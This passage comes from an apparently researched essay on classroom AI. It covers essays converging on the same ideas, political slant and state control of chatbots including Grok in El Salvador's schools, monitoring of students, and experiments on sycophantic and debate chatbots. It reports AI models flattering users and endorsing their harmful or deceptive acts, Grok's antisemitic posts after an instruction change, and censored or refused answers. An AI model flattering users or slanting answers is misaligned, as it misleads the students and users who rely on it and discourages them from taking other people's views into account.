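There is much less evidence about spoken discussion than about essays. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a finding by Yakura and colleagues that people have begun to use phrases typical of AI when they speak. That finding is about vocabulary, and students can use the same words to disagree. The experiments on essays make it likely that students who prepare for a seminar with the same chatbot arrive with similar points. They may drop those points within minutes if they have to answer one another, or they may read them out and stop.

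Even the suspicion that classmates are using AI could do harm. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 765 Americans about tools that alter text, voice or video. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the likelihood that others would use these tools at 71 and that they themselves would at 40. If students think the same way, they may suspect that three classmates who make the same point in a seminar copied it from a chatbot, even if each thought of it alone.

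### Can prompts or design keep variety?

Asking the AI for variety has worked poorly so far. Röttger's instruction to preserve people's positions had no clear effect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays. Each additional essay by a person added more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4, and changing the prompts and settings didn't close the gap. Asking a model to speak as a member of some group isn't reliable either. According to Sourati and colleagues, the answers often capture only the group's average opinion, and some repeat outsiders' stereotypes of it.

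Changes to how people get the help look more promising. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a repeat of Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, with only 97 people, in which the AI's ideas came from a range of invented characters. In the original, writers who got a single AI idea produced stories 0.87 points more alike on a 100-point scale. In the repeat, similarity fell by 0.49 points. That fall could easily be due to chance, so the write-up's heading overstates the result by calling it an increase in diversity. However, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 0.5, which makes a rise as large as the original one unlikely.

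Kumar and colleagues gave some of their writers two assistants, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The essays' similarity score was 0.737, almost the same as for people writing alone, and their quality was about the same as with one assistant. The difference in similarity between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant. The experiment also changed the models and the jobs at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. If the jobs alone made the difference, a school could get the benefit from a single model by giving it several roles.

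The order of work seems to matter too. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats homogenization as depending on which stages of writing people do themselves. Röttger's data support this idea. When the AI was given only a rating or bullet points, it shifted readers' impressions by more than 10 points on average, compared with about 5 or 6 when it rewrote or improved a full paragraph. This suggests that teachers could have students write a first draft before they open the chatbot, which would also have protected the six arguments about phones. Nobody has tested this approach with a real class over a term.

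All of these designs work only if people want to use them. Kumar's participants found two assistants less helpful and more overwhelming than one. One participant complained that ChatGPT, which the researchers had assigned to raise counterarguments, "just kept suggesting counterarguments and more things to address".

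## Who decides what classroom AI says about contested questions?

Students who write with the same chatbot can drift towards the same argument without anyone planning it. On some questions, though, somebody does care which argument they adopt. Smuha lists choices through which a provider can influence a chatbot's answers, including the training data, how the model is tuned afterwards and the limits placed on it. A government can press the provider over any of these choices.

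### Where an answer gets its slant

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot whether Taiwan is a country. A good answer is complicated because Taiwan elects its own government and has its own army, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and most countries have no formal diplomatic relations with it.

What classroom AI says about contested questions depends first on its training data. Much Chinese-language writing about Taiwan comes from places where the government controls what people publish, so a model can pick up Beijing's view even if its makers have no opinion. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this. Text from China's state-controlled media appears in training data, and a model trained further on such text gave more favourable answers about China's government. Commercial chatbots also answered more favourably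 in Chinese than in English, so a student who asks in Chinese at home may hear a different account from classmates who ask in English.

The human ratings that encourage sycophancy can also add a political slant. Companies often use these ratings to train a second program that predicts what raters will prefer. Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained such programs only to score true statements above false ones. The programs still scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, most strongly on topics such as climate and labour unions. A student who asks whether unions help workers may therefore get a left-leaning answer even though nobody set out to teach the model politics.

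Standing instructions are text that the company puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, traces this to new wording in its instructions about "politically incorrect" claims. By adding one line, a company could also make a history tutor explain a civil war as a terrorist uprising, or as a revolt of the poor against landowners. Every student who asked about the war's causes would get the new version the same day.

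Filters and refusals come last. Early users of DeepSeek's app saw it write part of an answer about a sensitive subject, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, then delete it and suggest another topic. American companies use refusals too. In 2024 Google set its Gemini chatbot to refuse questions about elections in many countries. A student who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but she can't see when an answer has left out the best argument on one side.

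These layers can come from different people. A school district or software company that builds a tutor on someone else's model writes its own standing instructions, and a chatbot that searches the web gives answers that also depend on which sites it searches. When an answer about Taiwan is slanted, even experts can find it hard to tell who slanted it.

### Measuring a lean

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), which Smuha relies on, Buyl and colleagues compared models from several countries. They asked each model to describe thousands of politically important people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had it rate how favourably each description presented the person. This avoids the problem that models often decline to state opinions. American and Chinese models differed in whom they described favourably, the same model differed between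 languages, and American models differed from one another on progressive values. These differences need not be intentional, despite what the title suggests. A Chinese company that trained a model mostly on Chinese text would get some of the same pattern by accident.

Students are more likely to ask a chatbot for help with an essay than for its opinion of a politician. In *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger and colleagues tested how models respond to requests for writing help, using 2.49 million prompts on 212 political issues. The ten models showed very similar biases, and on a subset of issues all ten were closer to the views of Democratic voters than Republican voters. If the models agree this much, a student who checks one chatbot against another may learn less than she expects.

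In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, which suggests that a school could reduce perceived slant by giving its AI a standing instruction to be neutral.

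In late 2025 the company Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test of its own models and its rivals'. The test gave each model pairs of matching requests, such as a request for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative, and an AI grader checked whether both got the same quality of help. Five of the six models scored between 89 and 97 percent, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic chose the topics and the measure, and the models are now old. This result doesn't contradict the others, because a model can help both sides equally when asked and still lean to one side when a student asks an open question.

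All these tests define the political centre by the opinions of a particular public. A model that favours public health insurance is left of centre in the United States but mainstream in Britain. A model that tells students that people are warming the planet also looks left-leaning to many Americans, because the parties disagree about climate change, but moving the model to the midpoint of American opinion would make it less accurate.

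Questionnaire results can also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that models gave different answers when forced to agree or disagree with a statement than when they could reply freely. Sometimes rewording the instructions was enough to change the answers. None of these studies tested a tutor with a school's own instructions or measured what students came to believe.

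### Chinese models and the party line

Chinese government rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and show that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. They must also prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and show that it refuses no more than 5 percent of those. The second requirement matters more for schools, because a model that refused every political question could not teach students the official view.

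In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual mistakes. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The United States is China's main rival in AI, so the center's choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but its result fits Pan and Xu's.

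Chinese models can still be good mathematics tutors, and many history questions have nothing to do with the Party. The risk is that a school picks a model because it explains fractions well and then also uses it for a unit on Hong Kong.

### The American order against "woke AI"

The 2025 US order that Smuha criticises is much narrower. It tells federal agencies to buy language models only if they are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be excluded. It allows slanted answers when the user asks for them or can readily see the slant. It doesn't bind schools, and a company that objects can refuse the contract, criticise the order or go to court.

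Supporters can point to evidence that chatbots lean left, and a conservative parent has good reason to care about that. But an order that defines neutrality partly by naming one side's ideas as dogma is a poor way to achieve it. A cautious company might have its model say less about racial discrimination to everyone, since maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two. A student who asks why Black Americans on average have less wealth would then get a less complete answer, even though the order never mentioned her school. Smuha names X and Meta among the companies that moved to comply, but doesn't show that their chatbots' answers to students changed.

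### Grok in El Salvador's schools

El Salvador is testing national control over classroom AI on a large scale. In December 2025 its president, Nayib Bukele, and Musk announced an agreement to bring Grok into the public schools. xAI (2025) promised to reach more than 5,000 schools and over a million students within two years, with tutoring that follows the national curriculum. The government would help build the system, and the partners would produce data sets and methods for use in other countries. Dinero's fuller Spanish version, *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, adds a promise of rules for governance, auditing and safety. It also describes Grok, which had praised Hitler five months earlier, as a system that puts objectivity and truth first.

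Neither partner explained in the announcement who would decide what Grok tells a class about El Salvador's own disputes, such as the civil war of 1980 to 1992 and the current state of emergency. A truth commission set up under the United Nations collected reports of acts of violence during the war and attributed about 85 percent of them to the army, its allies and death squads. Bukele has called both the war and the peace accords that ended it a farce. Under the state of emergency, in force since 2022, police have arrested tens of thousands of people as suspected gang members. The education ministry will determine what Grok teaches on these subjects if it keeps to the curriculum, but where it departs from the curriculum, its answers will depend on how xAI trained it.

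El Salvador's education ministry already controls language in schools without AI. In October 2025 it issued a memo banning "inclusive language", meaning Spanish word forms that avoid marking people as male or female. Teachers' unions quoted in El Salvador Now's *Teachers on inclusive language* (2025) replied that schools had more urgent problems, such as inadequate budgets. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) describes the ban as part of wider changes that include new rules on discipline and courtesy. A ministry relies on thousands of teachers to obey such a memo, and some won't, whereas a line in an AI tutor's standing instructions would apply to every sentence the tutor writes.

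Grok could also broaden what students learn. A student in a rural school with one approved textbook might ask it about the war and learn about the truth commission, but the answer she gets would depend on instructions that nobody outside the project can read.

The project has moved fast, though it is hard to tell how much of it involves Grok. The reform began in ten schools in 2024, according to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026). In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to support learning and technology in grades 2 to 11 in public schools. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador" that August, and that an executive of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the schools had got it for free.

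A week later Bukele announced that students in 171 pilot schools had scored about the same as the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. In June they had taken PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's PISA test for individual schools. Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports that the pilot had run for a little over a year, so it must have begun before the agreement with xAI. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as suppliers of AI tools alongside xAI.

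The result deserves more caution than it got in the headlines. Only 1,198 students took the test, about seven per school. Carranza (2026) reports in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that Bukele himself conceded the pilot schools were not a representative sample. The government had picked schools with basic infrastructure, an internet connection and a community willing to take part. Bukele also said that AI tutors alone could not explain the scores, because the pilot included teacher training and other support. More than 1,000 schools now take part, and he wants all public schools to join within 18 months. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show what students learn about the war or the emergency, because the test doesn't cover them.

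María Elena Enríquez, of the Central American University in San Salvador, argues that the government's messages leave out what the public would need to judge the project. In *La IA en la educación salvadoreña* (2026), she lists the omissions as the protection of personal data, opaque algorithms, dependence on private platforms and the procedures for evaluating results. Her essay analyses the government's messages and doesn't test what students learn, but these are the gaps that matter for contested questions. Without a published audit, a parent can't find out what the tutor tells her son about the peace accords. Officials seem proud of the light regulation. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes Stacy Herbert, who directs the National Bitcoin Office, calling the country "the World's AI Sandbox".

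### What would a fair answer look like?

Teachers have argued about their neutrality for decades, and Thomas Kelly's 1986 essay *Discussing Controversial Issues* is a classic account of the options. Classroom AI faces similar choices when, for example, a student in San Salvador or Chicago asks whether a government should suspend some legal rights to defeat gangs.

A neutral summary would report what the emergency changed, how many people police arrested, what happened to the murder rate and what human rights groups say. It is quick, and probably the best start for a student who knows nothing about the subject. But somebody chose the facts and their order, and a smooth summary hides those choices. It can also end the inquiry, because a student who reads a calm account that seems complete has little reason to ask more.

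The tool could instead set out the strongest case on each side, which gives the student more to weigh than a summary does. But somebody must then decide which disputes have two respectable sides, the problem behind Patrick Lin's question about Sway. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), advise teachers to teach open questions differently from settled ones. For example, it is settled that soldiers killed civilians at El Mozote in 1981, but whether emergency powers do more good than harm is an open question. A government that dislikes a settled fact has an interest in calling it open. Presenting two sides can also leave out a third, such as the view that the real remedy is jobs.

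Declining to answer contested questions protects the provider best but does the least for inquiry, since the student learns that the subject is somehow improper and takes her question to social media. It also requires a list of forbidden subjects, which is a political choice about which disagreements children may hear, as when a tool discusses tax cuts but not abortion.

Finally, a tool could argue for one side and say so. This comes closest to Mill's demand that people hear opponents who defend their view in earnest, though a chatbot only imitates earnestness. Students who know a source's slant can allow for it, but a ten-year-old may not know how to be skeptical of a friendly chatbot. Many students would also choose the tool that agrees with them. The governments and companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to disclose their products' slant.

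Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can only approximate neutrality, in different ways for different situations. That seems right for schools. When a question is open, the best default is usually for the AI to present the case for each side, as long as the teacher decides which questions are open and the class can see the AI's instructions. An AI that guides a conversation between two students also has to be fair to both, which is why the makers of Sway, one such tool, have tested it for neutrality.

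### Advice for individuals, or for citizens?

A balanced answer can still treat a public question as a private one. A chatbot asked how to respond to a fight at school might offer sensible tips on staying calm but leave out a class representative's duties to the class. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* that this happens because models represent people as independent individuals first, whereas democracy depends on roles, responsibilities, relationships and shared purposes.

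Ceresa and Ceresa tested this by looking inside three models. While a model processes a text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can give it contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and find the direction in which the two sets of numbers differ. They can then measure how far the model's state points in that direction when it processes a new text. Ceresa and Ceresa did this for honesty and for civic ideas, using everyday judgement calls that didn't mention citizenship. Honesty scored 0.707 and civic role scored −0.047, which is close to zero. In a newer model, honesty rose to 0.905, but the civic scores didn't improve.

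The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, all small and several years old, so the scores may not hold for the systems students use today. The finding also concerns a model's default perspective, before anyone has framed the question. The models did recognise civic reasoning as a category, and a teacher can supply a role by writing "answer as a member of the student council". A direction inside a model is also only indirect evidence of what the model writes. Starting from the individual is a reasonable default when a stranger asks for advice. The study gives teachers a reason to ask for the civic side of a question, but it doesn't show that chatbots make students more individualistic.

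### Being watched while asking

Part of the hopeful case was that a student can try out an unpopular view on a chatbot without fear of gossip or a bad grade. That assumes nobody else reads the conversation. Schools have good reasons to read it, such as noticing when a student writes about suicide or finding mistakes in the tutor's answers. In El Salvador, the reform includes tracking students' learning in real time, according to Estrategia & Negocios.

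In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, 58 percent of students at schools that monitor online activity said they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because of the monitoring. Eighty percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. Some of that caution is harmless, such as not looking for pornography in class. The survey results are also self-reported.

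Better evidence comes from adults. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. In a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, many participants reminded of government surveillance became less willing to voice an opinion online when they thought most people disagreed.

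Neither study involved students or chatbots, and a teacher is less frightening than an intelligence agency. But teachers give grades, and some reluctant students already fear being marked down for their views. In a country where police have arrested tens of thousands of people under emergency powers, a teenager may avoid asking a government tutor whether the arrests were fair, even if no official would ever read the question. Schools could lower the risk by keeping political questions out of the records teachers see and telling students exactly who can read what.

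### Textbooks have always had a slant

Defenders of classroom AI can reply that none of this is new. States choose textbooks, and in 2020 the *New York Times* showed that California and Texas editions of the same American history books told the story differently. Teachers have opinions too. Governments can also shape young people's politics through the curriculum, without chatbots. *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, examined a new politics curriculum that China's provinces introduced in different years. It found that university students who had been taught the new curriculum at school viewed China's system of government more favourably and free markets more sceptically.

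The comparison is fair, and it should make people less sentimental about schools before AI. Chatbots do have one advantage over textbooks, because a student can ask for an objection that a textbook leaves out. But a textbook is the same for every reader and its text doesn't change, so a parent, a journalist or a rival publisher can read it through and object to a specific passage. A chatbot gives each student a different answer, has no edition that others can inspect, and can change overnight, as Grok did. A decision made in California can also affect classrooms in countries whose voters have no say in it.

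Schools can also find it harder to refuse an AI tool than a textbook, which they can replace with another. In 2026 Google told schools that they could keep its search engine only if they accepted its AI tools, according to Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*. Fairfax County in Virginia had already built a browser plug-in that hides the AI answers, and New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines. Large districts can afford such measures, while small ones mostly accept what the company provides.

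In Iceland's national pilot, several hundred teachers use Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for tasks such as planning lessons, and students don't use the chatbots for now, according to the National Education Policy Center (NEPC). A slanted paragraph about a war can still reach a class this way, but a teacher has to read it first.

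## Does talking with AI help people understand those they disagree with?

A student who asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her roommate can't check the answer in a book, as she could with a factual question about Taiwan, and the chatbot has heard only her side. If it sides with her, she has less reason to wonder how the quarrel looks to her roommate. Many young people bring such questions to AI. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations.

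### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, side with people who ask about their own behaviour. They used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. They also used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Readers had voted against the writer in all 2,000 posts.

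On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. They sided with 51 percent of the Reddit writers whom readers had blamed. For advice and harmful acts, the percentages count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model took a clear position in 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so the percentages leave out most of those replies.

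The approval was often indirect. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money. The reply did not mention how the girlfriend might feel.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or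 otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

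The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. But a half-point difference in willingness to apologise is still large for one short chat. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed these effects.

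Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Stanford University reports that participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. A student who asks a chatbot for a neutral opinion may therefore mistake a flattering reply for one.

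### Compared with what?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that Cheng and colleagues' human comparison may not reflect real social life, since people flatter one another too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. In reply, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline suits a system that people use as adviser, editor and assistant. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute for the comparison because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. They don't know whether close friends would have sided with the user as often.

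Meng's objection weakens the 49 percent figure more than it weakens the experiments. If a student's best friend would have flattered her too, the chatbot's flattery isn't unusual, but it could still make her less likely to apologise.

The 49 percent figure also depends on the AI model that Cheng and colleagues used to classify replies as approving or disapproving. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this model misclassified some replies, and describes longer instructions meant to correct it, which specify, for example, that criticism of somebody else doesn't count as challenging the user. The models that wrote the replies are also old by now. OpenAI changed GPT-5 in 2025 to make it less sycophantic, though it still flattered people a good deal on a test of open-ended personal questions, and newer models may do better.

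The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved but included no neutral chatbot, a weakness that matters more for schools. The ratings therefore can't show whether flattery made people stubborn or criticism made them sorry. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), telling it to stay impartial and offer several perspectives. In one experiment, 1,099 people dealt with conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those with the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. So criticism may explain much of the difference in the earlier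 experiments, or people may hear approval in neutral replies as well. Either way, a school would probably gain little by replacing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, and would need one that asks students what the other person would say.

Warning students that chatbots flatter their users seems to give them little protection by itself. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning about its flattery, with or without a statement of the harm it can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues had hoped that such notices, or lessons about sycophancy, might help users. A term of lessons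 could still do more than a banner.

### Weeks of conversation

In their main study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans, chosen to match the census, to discuss personal topics every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. The flattered participants ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and the researchers think this comparison made human company less satisfying. Flattery didn't change their intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

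Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and say which they would like to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent, who said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants did not choose the flattering chatbot, so some people would willingly use one that challenges them.

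Another trial had more encouraging results. Walker and colleagues summarise a 2026 experiment by Chan and colleagues in which 134 university students wrote about their social dilemmas every day for 14 days. Some had an AI companion that affirmed them, others had one that asked empathic questions or one that gave general support, and the rest kept a journal without AI. All three companions improved students' social self-efficacy (their belief that they can handle social situations) by similar amounts. The affirming companion increased positive feelings the most. The one that asked questions brought the widest range of social and emotional gains and the largest drop in negative feelings.

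Chan's finding that students felt more capable socially is compatible with Ibrahim's finding that participants became less satisfied with other people, because the two trials measured different things and used different comparisons. Any attentive chatbot may be better than a diary, and a flattering chatbot may still be worse than a neutral one. Students who believe they can handle a disagreement may not handle it well, and only the other person could confirm that they do. Walker and colleagues point out that Chan's companions were built for social support, so the trial doesn't show what ordinary use of AI for schoolwork does to students' social skills.

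### Liking, agreeing and understanding

Researchers have also built chatbots to reduce hostility between people who disagree about politics. They often describe success as "reducing polarization", a phrase that covers three different outcomes.

Suppose a student thinks everyone should be allowed to vote by post. After talking with a chatbot, she might feel warmer towards opponents but still think their reasons are silly. She might change her mind without feeling any warmer towards the people she now agrees with. Or she might learn that many opponents worry about ballots that arrive late and relatives who fill in each other's forms, and be able to explain these concerns in words they would accept, without liking the opponents better or agreeing with them.

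Inquiry depends mostly on understanding, because a student can't answer an objection she can't state. Warmer feelings help too, since people who despise each other rarely stay in a discussion long enough to learn anything. A changed opinion is harder to judge, because it is a gain if the student found better reasons but not if the chatbot was merely more articulate than she was.

### Defending your own side, or the other one

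Teachers have long asked students to argue for a position they reject, and experiments with classroom debates suggest that this makes students' opinions less extreme. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) therefore expected the same effect with an AI opponent. They recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans online. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 about a subject such as postal voting, trade unions or oil drilling, typically for about 16 minutes, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. They randomly assigned each person to defend either their own view or the opposite one.

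The chatbot always took the other side. A supporter of postal voting who defended it therefore heard the case against it, while one who had to argue against it heard the chatbot defend her own view.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had defended their own view had softened more than people who had argued the other side. The gap between their ratings of people who agreed with them on the issue and people who didn't had shrunk by 0.21 standard deviations more, and their own opinions had moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side. Zhu and colleagues had predicted the opposite for feelings. They think the chatbot's arguments explain much of the result, because people who defended their own view heard a fluent case against it and reconsidered, while the others heard a fluent case for what they already believed and had little reason to.

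The comparison with writing alone is less certain because few people wrote essays. Among those who defended their own view, opinions moved 0.43 standard deviations further with the chatbot than with an essay. The difference in feelings was 0.33, which could be due to chance. Among those who argued the other side, the chatbot added nothing on either measure. People who argued the other side with the chatbot also reported understanding that side's perspective less during the task than people who wrote an opposing essay alone, by 0.53 standard deviations.

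Fourteen days later, 350 participants chose to return and argue about a new subject. The warmer feelings from the first session had faded, though the comparison isn't exact because the questions now concerned people divided over a different issue. People who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about how often they try to see things from other people's point of view, but they had shown no gain during the first session. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remembered the arguments they had made up themselves after forgetting the chatbot's.

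The evidence for this gain in understanding is thin, though a real gain would be good news for teachers who use devil's advocate exercises. The gain was 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and they looked at several periods without adjusting for the added chance of a fluke. A third of participants didn't return, and only ten essay writers were left for comparison. The increase over the whole study wasn't statistically significant. The measure of understanding was also participants' own account of their habits, and nobody tested whether they could state the other side's case.

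When people argued against their own view, a chatbot that looked for common ground reduced hostility more than one that tried to win, by 0.26 standard deviations. When people defended their own view, the chatbot's style made no clear difference. About 17 percent of those who were supposed to argue against their own view never did, although the researchers paid well and offered some people a bonus. A teacher would probably find that a similar share of students can't or won't do it.

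### Passing for a believer

Students can also practise arguing the other side without AI. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Here, judges guess whether someone who argues for a view really holds it. The 203 participants, mostly students, either debated a classmate in an anonymous text chat or wrote a statement alone, on subjects such as abortion law. They were randomly assigned to argue for their own side or the other. They did best if the judges found their arguments stronger and believed they were sincere.

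Among those who wrote for the other side, about 60 percent felt warmer towards their opponents straight afterwards, but only 38 percent did about two weeks later. Among those who debated from the other side, about 45 percent felt warmer at first and nearly half did two weeks later. Opinions moved towards the other side in both groups and mostly stayed there.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that debate makes warmer feelings last, but their evidence is inconclusive. They ran all the debates first and all the writing sessions later, around the 2024 presidential election, so the two groups differed in more than the task. Only 50 people wrote statements. At the follow-up, debaters who had argued the other side weren't clearly warmer than debaters who had defended their own. The conclusion is still plausible, because a live opponent forces a student to work out what a believer would say next.

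Changes in debate partners weren't correlated, so the particular opponent seems to have mattered little. Gamba and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model could play the opponent. Zhu's results suggest some caution. When a student argues against her own view, her opponent defends it. A classmate may defend it no better than she could, while GPT-5.1 defends it very well. Until a trial compares the two kinds of opponent, the safer plan is for students to defend their own view against the AI and to argue the other side with a classmate or on paper.

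### Partisans with unexpected opinions

People usually expect someone from the other party to disagree with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot to vary a partner's party and opinions separately, which is hard to do with real partners. The 1,983 American participants each chose a political issue and described their position, then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked with a chatbot that claimed to share their party and agreed with them.

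Before the conversation, participants rated their own party about 47 points warmer than the other party on a 0–100 scale. After talking with a member of the other party who agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 points smaller than in the comparison group, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. After talking with a member of their own party who disagreed, the gap was 3.1 points smaller, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Kim and colleagues count both as lower polarization, but only the first group became much warmer towards opponents.

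A chatbot that played a typical opponent, one from the other party who disagreed with the participant, also seemed to reduce the gap by 3 points. But that effect disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the people who had correctly identified the chatbot's side. People's own opinions didn't become more or less extreme in any group.

Almost all of these changes were gone when 1,627 of the participants were surveyed again at least four weeks later. The exception was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still thought their party was further from their own view. In 2026 Kim and colleagues described a chatbot like theirs as a tool for studying how contact works rather than a replacement for talking to people, which seems right given that most of the effects faded within weeks.

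People least liked talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, even when it was presented as a member of their own party. But those who talked to a chatbot from the opposing party that disagreed with them engaged most with what it said and explained themselves most fully. Enjoyment was a poor guide to how much people engaged, as it was to how much they learned in the learning trials.

### Moving people towards the middle

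Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, built a chatbot on GPT-4o to persuade people to adopt a moderate position. In his first experiment, 811 Americans had up to six minutes to talk about aid to Ukraine. The chatbot argued to half of them that support should stay at its current level, whichever side they started on. Polarization of opinion fell about 20 percentage points more in this group than in the other, and part of the difference remained a month later. Participants also said they understood people with different opinions better, but most measures of how they felt about those people hardly changed.

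The other half of the participants talked to a chatbot that Walter calls neutral. Its instructions were to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinion. It was neutral about Ukraine but flattered the user, so part of the 20 points may come from the chatbot hardening opinions. Kim and colleagues' comparison group has the same problem, since those people talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

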